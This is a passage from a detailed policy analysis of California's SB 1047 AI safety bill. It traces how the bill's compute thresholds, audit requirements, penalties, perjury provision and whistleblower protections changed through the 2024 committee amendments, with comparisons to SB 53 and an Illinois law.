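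The case for allowing the thresholds to be updated by regulation was that lawmakers could not expect a number chosen in 2024 to stay right. The staff acknowledged that the number could prove too high or too low, and added that raising it might be necessary simply "to avoid overwhelming the Frontier Model Division". The power also addresses the coalition's April complaint that the thresholds would soon be obsolete, although the staff did not present it as a concession.

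The argument against reviewing the thresholds every year was that it reduced legal certainty. Although Ng's complaint about an unelected body changing the thresholds was partly unfair, as discussed earlier, a company needs to know which rules will apply to a project before it commits money. An annual review made that harder, because planning, training and releasing a model can take longer than a year.

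The June text also had no rule for models that already existed. Suppose a company fine-tunes a covered model with 10^25 operations in 2026, when the threshold is 3 × 10^25, and sells access to the result. In 2028 the Division lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24. Under a literal reading of the bill, the fine-tuned model is now a covered model and the company is its developer. The company can start certifying compliance and hire an auditor, but it can't meet the requirement to write a safety protocol before training, because the training is already finished. The Division could have exempted older models in its regulations, and a sensible regulator would have, but the bill didn't require it to.

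Supporters of agency rules can reply that California already regulates other fields this way. The state's Air Resources Board sets emission limits for cars, and manufacturers plan around them. The public also gets notice of regulations and a chance to comment, and the Legislature can overrule them. But carmakers always know that emissions law applies to them, and only the limit changes. The Division would have decided whether a company had any duties at all, a decision lawmakers more often make themselves.

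The bill could have removed most of the uncertainty while keeping the Division's power to change the thresholds. Applying new thresholds only to models whose training began at least a year later would have protected existing products, and a minimum cost for fine-tuning would have protected small teams. Wiener added the minimum cost in August. The June version gave the Division the most freedom where small companies were most exposed and very little freedom to cover cheaper but capable new models, although covering those models turned out to be the greater need by 2026. SB 53 relies on annual recommendations to the Legislature, which avoids the legal problem but makes updates much slower.

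The June record contains no objection to this power. This is unsurprising because the letters the staff quoted were about the bill in print, and opponents had barely seen the amendments that added the power.

### Where the audit requirement came from

The spring versions of the bill required developers to ensure that staff followed the safety protocol, in part by conducting audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". A company could therefore have decided that outside auditors were not appropriate and used its own employees.

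The Future of Life Institute objected to this in comments that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April, writing that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It proposed that Wiener either let the Division audit developers itself or require independent audits by third parties that the Division had certified. The committee's staff also suggested "authorizing or mandating government or accredited third-party auditing", and thought that independent audits might be critical because such complex technology would be difficult to oversee.

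Wiener did not adopt this at first. The staff's summary of the March text describes an accreditation process without saying it was optional, but the 16 April text, two weeks after the hearing, calls it optional, and Wiener kept it that way on 5 June. The Assembly's privacy committee then made audits compulsory from 2028, using auditors accredited by the Division, which was almost exactly the institute's second proposal.

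The Assembly staff very probably knew of that proposal, since they quoted the Senate committee's analysis at length, called it comprehensive and said they would not repeat it. But their explanation of the audit requirement does not mention the institute or the Senate staff. The Assembly staff wrote only that the bill already had an optional scheme and that the amendments would make auditing mandatory. The institute is also missing from the June list of registered supporters, although its representative spoke for the bill at the hearing. The institute asked first and the committee adopted a nearly identical design, but the record doesn't show that the request caused the amendment. A committee that found an accreditation scheme already in the bill could easily have thought of making it compulsory.

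### What the auditors would have checked

The committee's version required an accredited auditor to certify that a developer had met its duties under the bill before the developer used a covered model or made it available. Under the bill as it stood in the spring, accredited auditors would have checked developers against the Division's best practices and standards.

An auditor can easily confirm that a protocol exists, that a senior employee is responsible for it and that the planned tests took place. But the duties also included reasonable safeguards and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Compliance with those is harder to certify, because an auditor has to judge what people might do with an unreleased model. Competent auditors could disagree, and a cautious one might refuse to certify compliance.

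Such a refusal could have stopped a release. The staff insisted that the bill did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". This was clearly true until 2028, since a developer would have judged its own model and faced a lawsuit if it judged badly. From 2028, it would have needed advance approval from a private firm accredited by the state. That system would have been similar to licensing, except that a developer could have tried another auditor after a refusal, which it can't do with a licensing office.

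The committee also made no provision for a delay in accrediting auditors, although it included a fallback in case the Division missed its deadline for the thresholds. If the Division had accredited no auditors by 1 January 2028, no developer could lawfully have released a new covered model. Such a delay was a real possibility, because the Division was new and the field had few experienced auditors.

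On 20 June the committee dropped "as appropriate" from the older clause about auditing the safety protocol, which now required audits "including through third-party auditors". Read literally, the clause would have required developers to use outside auditors as soon as the law took effect, with the 2028 date applying only to the certificate.

### The annual audit of 3 July

The Assembly Judiciary Committee's amendments removed these problems by changing what the audit was for. Under the California Legislature's 3 July text, a developer no longer needed a certificate before release. From 2028, it would instead hire an outside auditor every year to examine its compliance independently and write a report covering:

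- the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any failures to comply, with recommendations for improvement;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority.

The lead auditor had to sign the report, and the developer had to send its latest report to the Division with its annual certificate. The committee also deleted the older clause on auditing the protocol, so developers had no duty to conduct any audits before 2028.

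An annual report could not have delayed a release, and it would have given the state more information than a certificate. A company that met every requirement but one might have quickly corrected the problem and received a certificate without the Division ever learning of the failure, whereas the report had to describe it. But the report might have come months after the company released a dangerous model, which would have been too late if the model's weights were open.

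The committee also removed accreditation. The Division would only publish guidance on how to conduct an audit, and the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. The July text required an "independent audit" but did not define independence. A firm that earned most of its income from one laboratory, or had helped write the protocol it was auditing, could have claimed to qualify. The institute had asked for state-certified auditors partly to prevent this.

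The change also removed half of the reason for the new board, since the Division would no longer accredit anybody. The Division kept its power over the thresholds, and the board meant to supervise it stayed in the bill. In August, legislators removed the Division from the bill and gave some of its functions to the Government Operations Agency, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The final bill kept the board within that agency and moved the annual audits up to 2026.

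In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said SB 1047 had required risk assessments and safeguards, "subject to third-party auditing, before releasing the models". That description fits the committee's own June 2024 version of the bill better than the version Newsom vetoed, which required an annual audit.

SB 53 does not require outside audits. Illinois was the first state to require them of large frontier developers, in a law signed in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Like the audits in SB 1047's July text, the Illinois audits are annual and independent and start in 2028.

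## Penalties, perjury and whistleblowers

Only the Attorney General could take a developer to court for breaking SB 1047's rules. Auditors and the Frontier Model Division had no power to punish violations. Officers who lied in the certificates they signed for a developer risked prosecution for perjury, and employees who reported violations were protected from retaliation. These provisions stayed much the same from March until the Assembly Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 2 July. By then, opponents were claiming that the perjury provision would send start-up founders to prison for honest mistakes.

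### What the Attorney General could ask for

The Attorney General could sue on reasonable cause to believe that somebody was violating the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), whose staff summarised the March text, a court could then grant:

- an injunction or restraining order, which could require the developer to delete the model and its weights;
- an order for a full shutdown;
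- damages for the people affected;
- a civil penalty.

The first three required harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the penalty did not. If a developer trained a covered model without writing a safety protocol, the state could seek a penalty before anything went wrong but could not take the model away.

The penalty could reach 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million excluding labour, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. If each later violation carried its own penalty, as the wording suggests, a company could owe $70 million for three violations and $100 million for four.

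The same penalty limits applied to every violation, from releasing a dangerous model to missing the deadline of ten business days for a developer to send the Division a copy of a changed protocol. A judge would surely have treated these two violations very differently, but the bill gave no scale for doing so.

The penalty alone was a weak deterrent for a large company. A first penalty was at most $10 million, so a company that skipped a $5 million test, a cost within Painter's estimate, would have saved money on average unless the chance of paying the full penalty was above 50 per cent. For a $500,000 test, that threshold was 5 per cent. Damages mattered more, since they could be fifty times the largest first penalty if a violation led to a disaster at the bill's $500 million minimum.

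The penalty clause was also a poor fit for operators of computing clusters, who had duties under the bill but did not develop models. If an operator failed to identify a customer, a court would have had to decide whether to base the penalty on the cost of the customer's model, which the customer might not have trained yet. The final text solved this by limiting operators' penalties to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million on related violations.

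### Companies that hide behind subsidiaries

A developer could try to avoid paying these sums by placing its model in a subsidiary with almost no money. The spring texts therefore made affiliated companies jointly and severally liable in some cases, so the state could collect the whole amount from any of them. The Senate committee's summary gives two conditions for ignoring the legal separation between companies: that they had designed their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", and that the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or an injunction.

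The summary does not make clear whether a court had to find both conditions. This could have mattered to an honest company, because many firms keep research, sales and property in separate subsidiaries for tax reasons, which might make a penalty harder to collect even if nobody intended that. If the second condition alone had been enough, the parent company would still have had to pay. The final text required both conditions.

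### The work left over in June

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote most of the bill in June but left enforcement and whistleblower protection for later. Its summary of those provisions is nearly identical to the one Senate staff had written for the March text. The committee recorded Wiener's agreement to restructure the enforcement scheme and expand whistleblower protections "in collaboration with the Assembly Judiciary Committee", which was next to consider the bill and normally handles civil liability.

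The staff did not say what was wrong with the existing scheme or who had complained about it. Elsewhere in the analysis they quoted CalChamber's objection to "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability", but did not link it to Wiener's promise. Much of the campaign by start-ups and investors came after the analysis, so the campaign probably did not prompt the decision to rework these clauses, though it may have influenced what followed.

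The privacy committee listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights nonprofit, and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, as "support if amended". Its analysis does not give their conditions or quote their letters. Neither group spoke for or against the bill at the 2 July hearing, so the hearing does not show whether they prompted the July amendments or were satisfied with them.

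### What changed on 3 July

At the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing, Wiener accepted the committee's amendments on enforcement and whistleblowers, along with some technical changes left over from the privacy committee. He said he had worked on them with the Judiciary Committee, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

| Provision | 20 June text | 3 July text |
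|---|---|---|
| Who could sue under the bill | The Attorney General | No change |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour; 30 per cent for later violations | The same percentages of the market price of the computing power used in training |
| When a court could order a shutdown or deletion | After harm, or on an imminent risk or threat to public safety | After death, bodily harm, theft or harm to property, or on an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
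| Certificates of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No change |
| Whose disclosures the bill protected | Employees of the developer | Also employees of its contractors and subcontractors |
| What they could report | That the developer was violating the bill | Also that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken a rule |
| Reporting inside the company | Notice to employees of their rights | Notice, and an anonymous channel for complaints |

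The new basis for the penalty matched the bill's definition of a covered model, which already used the market price of computing. It also removed some disputes over what counted as a development cost. For a company that spent $100 million on computing and $40 million on data, the maximum first penalty fell from $14 million to $10 million under the July text. The limit could rise for a company that owned its chips. If it had spent $70 million on a training run worth $110 million at market prices, its maximum went from $7 million to $11 million.

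A newly trained model was covered only if its training used more than $100 million of computing, so the maximum penalty for a developer's first violation was always at least $10 million. The maximum could be lower for fine-tuned models. A company that spent $30 million on computing to turn someone else's model into a new covered model would presumably have faced a maximum of $3 million, if a court counted only the company's own training.

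The amendments replaced the single word "harm", which might have included a damaged reputation, with a list of harms that could justify a shutdown or deletion. The threshold was still far lower than the bill's definition of critical harm, because the list included theft of property, even of one laptop. Courts weigh an order against the damage it is meant to prevent, so a judge would have been very unlikely to order the deletion of a $100 million model over a stolen laptop. But the low threshold let the state act after a small incident that revealed a much larger danger.

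In either version, an order to delete an open-weight model would not have reached the copies that other people had downloaded.

### How narrow was the liability?

Joe Patterson, who also sat on the Judiciary Committee, told Wiener that he liked the idea of testing models but thought the penalties might be "heavy handed". He wondered whether the state could require tests and reports first. He also worried that penalties might drive investment away from California. Wiener answered that a developer could not escape the law by moving to Miami, because it would apply to any company doing business in California.

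Wiener's main reassurance was that the bill had no private right of action, so injured people could not sue under it. He said the Attorney General lacked the capacity "to run around suing everyone" and, on housing, had filed only a few lawsuits in extreme cases. That was a fair answer to a company afraid of constant litigation, but such limited enforcement also made the penalties less useful, since a developer tempted to skip a test could expect that the state would probably never sue.

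He overstated the limits on lawsuits when he told Patterson that developers could be sued only if they had failed to do what the bill required and a catastrophe had followed. Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for a violation even if it had hurt nobody. This power was one of the bill's most important features, because a lawsuit after a mass-casualty attack comes too late for the victims. In August, legislators limited the penalties on developers to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent danger.

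Wiener also called the bill's liability "profoundly more narrow" than ordinary tort law, under which anyone injured by a product can already sue its maker. Patterson, who said he was not a lawyer, asked why the bill should add a role for the Attorney General if people could already sue. Wiener replied that the bill defined a responsibility that tort law left vague, and that testing would reduce the number of injuries people had to sue over.

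SB 1047 would have added to tort law without replacing any of it, because its duties were in addition to those under other laws. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury that the law was meant to prevent. Someone hurt by a model could therefore have sued under ordinary law and cited the developer's violation of SB 1047 as evidence. The March text seems to have allowed for such cases, because it called for the Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions for suits by injured individuals. A developer that had followed the bill could have used its compliance in its defence, though this would not have guaranteed that it won.

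The bill required reasonable assurance and reasonable safeguards, and a developer that had provided them was not in violation, whatever happened later. Laura Bennett, speaking for CalChamber, described a much harsher bill. She said developers would have to guarantee that they could prevent certain harms, and compared this to making an engine's designer "automatically liable" for a dangerous car someone else built around it. Wiener accepted the comparison and used it to defend the bill, since manufacturers of cars and planes also have to follow safety procedures even though drivers and pilots can misuse their products. Bennett also wanted the law to hold bad actors accountable instead of developers, the argument Kagan had answered at the town hall.

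Damon Connolly, a member of the committee, raised the case for penalties by asking the bill's opponents whether the public should rely on companies' promises when the possible harm was catastrophic. The largest companies had already promised, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, that they would test their models. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified against the bill, answered that the risks and the tests were still hypothetical. He proposed public funding for research on better benchmarks, and expected pressure from customers and competitors to make companies use credible ones. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that companies' priorities change, and cited Meta's decision to disband its responsible-AI team.

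Stoica's proposal would have worked for tests whose results a company wants to advertise, such as mathematics tests, where a high score helps sell the model. But a company that finds its model can help design a nerve agent has a reason to publish nothing and release the model anyway. Legal penalties are most useful in that situation.

### Could a founder go to prison for a mistake?

Y Combinator warned in a June letter that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people might misuse their software. Wiener rejected the claim in a written reply to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July, and again at the committee hearing the next day, where a representative of Andreessen Horowitz registered opposition. Wiener told members that the bill had "a standard perjury provision" like those for tax returns and driving-licence applications, and that it applied to people who lied,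 not people who made mistakes. He called the claim a scare tactic. Ash Kalra, the committee's chair, said he had read Wiener's six-page response and found it "very thorough".

California's Penal Code supports Wiener on the main point. A person commits perjury by wilfully making an important statement they know to be false, either under oath or in a certificate signed under penalty of perjury. The maximum sentence is four years. Someone who makes a false statement but honestly believes it is true is not guilty.

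Wiener did not mention that the code treats an unqualified statement by someone who does not know whether it is true like a statement the person knows to be false. For example, the rule would cover a chief technology officer who certifies without qualification that the company carried out every test in its protocol, but does not know whether it did.

- The first has read the results and believes them. The tests missed a dangerous ability, which an attacker later uses. This is not perjury.
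- The second cancelled half the tests to meet a launch date. This is perjury, even if the model never harms anyone.
- The third signed without asking whether the tests had taken place, and they had not. A prosecutor could bring a case, although an honest belief that the staff had done their work would be a defence.

The privacy committee's June amendments helped careful officers avoid the third situation. They required each annual certificate to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, which materials the officer had reviewed, what testing supported the certificate and which outside parties the company had relied on. An officer who followed these steps would have had a written record of good faith, but inventing them would have added several false statements that a prosecutor could use.

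The June amendments also changed what officers had to swear to. While the exemption existed, a developer might have to certify a judgement about a model's capabilities, sometimes before training it. Afterwards, officers certified that the company had complied with its duties. The annual certificate had to state which critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, and assess the risk that the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent them. An officer could therefore sign it truthfully while admitting that some danger remained. Bennett told the committee that developers would still have to certify "that a model will not lead to certain outcomes", but the June text did not require this.

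The fear of prison was therefore mostly unfounded, especially for founders of small companies, whose models would not have cost enough to be covered. Opponents had a smaller but valid complaint that an officer had to swear to compliance with the bill's vague standards of reasonableness. A prosecutor would have struggled to prove that such a statement was a deliberate lie, but an investigation is unpleasant even for someone who is never charged. Wiener had promised that only the Attorney General could sue, but that did not rule out perjury charges, which county district attorneys can bring.

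A developer could still face a civil penalty for an honest mistake. The Attorney General had to prove a violation, but not a lie, and a developer that sincerely believed in an unreasonably weak set of tests could have committed one. The good-faith protection in the spring texts had covered some errors of this kind, but the June amendments removed it along with the exemption.

The July text kept the perjury provision, although the committee was rewriting the enforcement section when this argument was most intense. Wiener evidently saw no need to drop the provision in response to a claim he considered false. The August amendments removed it.

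### What an employee could report

Under the spring texts, a developer could not prevent an employee from giving information to the Attorney General, or retaliate against one who did, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was violating the bill. Developers had to tell everyone working on covered models about these rights. The Attorney General could publish a complaint or a summary of it if this served the public interest.

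According to CalMatters, Wiener told the privacy committee in June that the whistleblower protections had been in the bill "since the very beginning". They partly duplicated California's Labor Code, which already protected employees who reported suspected violations of the law to a government agency or to their managers. If SB 1047 had become law, the Labor Code would also have covered reports of suspected violations of SB 1047.

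Neither law did much for an employee who thought a model was dangerous but could not point to a broken rule. This was a central complaint of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that current and former employees of leading AI companies published in early June. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. The privacy committee's staff opened their analysis with an extract from the letter and wrote that the bill sought to strengthen companies' "weak obligations" to share what they knew.

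The July amendments largely filled this gap. An engineer could now report that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company had met all its duties, and even if the model was too small for the bill to cover. The second extension mattered because the compute threshold was only a rough guide to danger. If a laboratory had trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and staff found that it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, SB 1047 would not have required the company to report the finding, but it would have protected an employee who did.

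Extending whistleblower protection to contractors mattered because AI companies often hire outside specialists to attack a model before release, and these people may be the first to learn what it can do. The June text would not have protected a biologist at a testing firm who told the Attorney General that an AI company had ignored her results. The July text would have prohibited both the AI company and her own employer from punishing her.

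The anonymous internal channel let employees raise concerns without going to the state. A company can often correct a fault faster than a regulator can understand it, and a complaint on file makes it harder for executives to say later that nobody told them. In a small team, though, anonymity may not last long. If only three people have seen a test result, a manager who reads a complaint about it will have a good idea who wrote it.

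The open letter plausibly influenced these amendments, but the evidence is incomplete. The staff who recorded Wiener's promise to expand the protections had clearly read the letter, and the July wording addressed the letter's complaint about risks that break no law. At the hearing, however, Wiener said only that he accepted the changes, without explaining where they came from.

Legislators later narrowed part of this, so that the bill sent to Newsom protected reports of unreasonable risk only if they concerned a covered model. The engineer with the smaller model would have lost the new protection. The bill still protected contractors' employees, and it let people report to the Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General. *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions*, by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, also describes a right to ask a court for a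 temporary or preliminary injunction against retaliation. A dismissed employee could have sought her job back while the case continued, when she might still have been able to influence the model's release.
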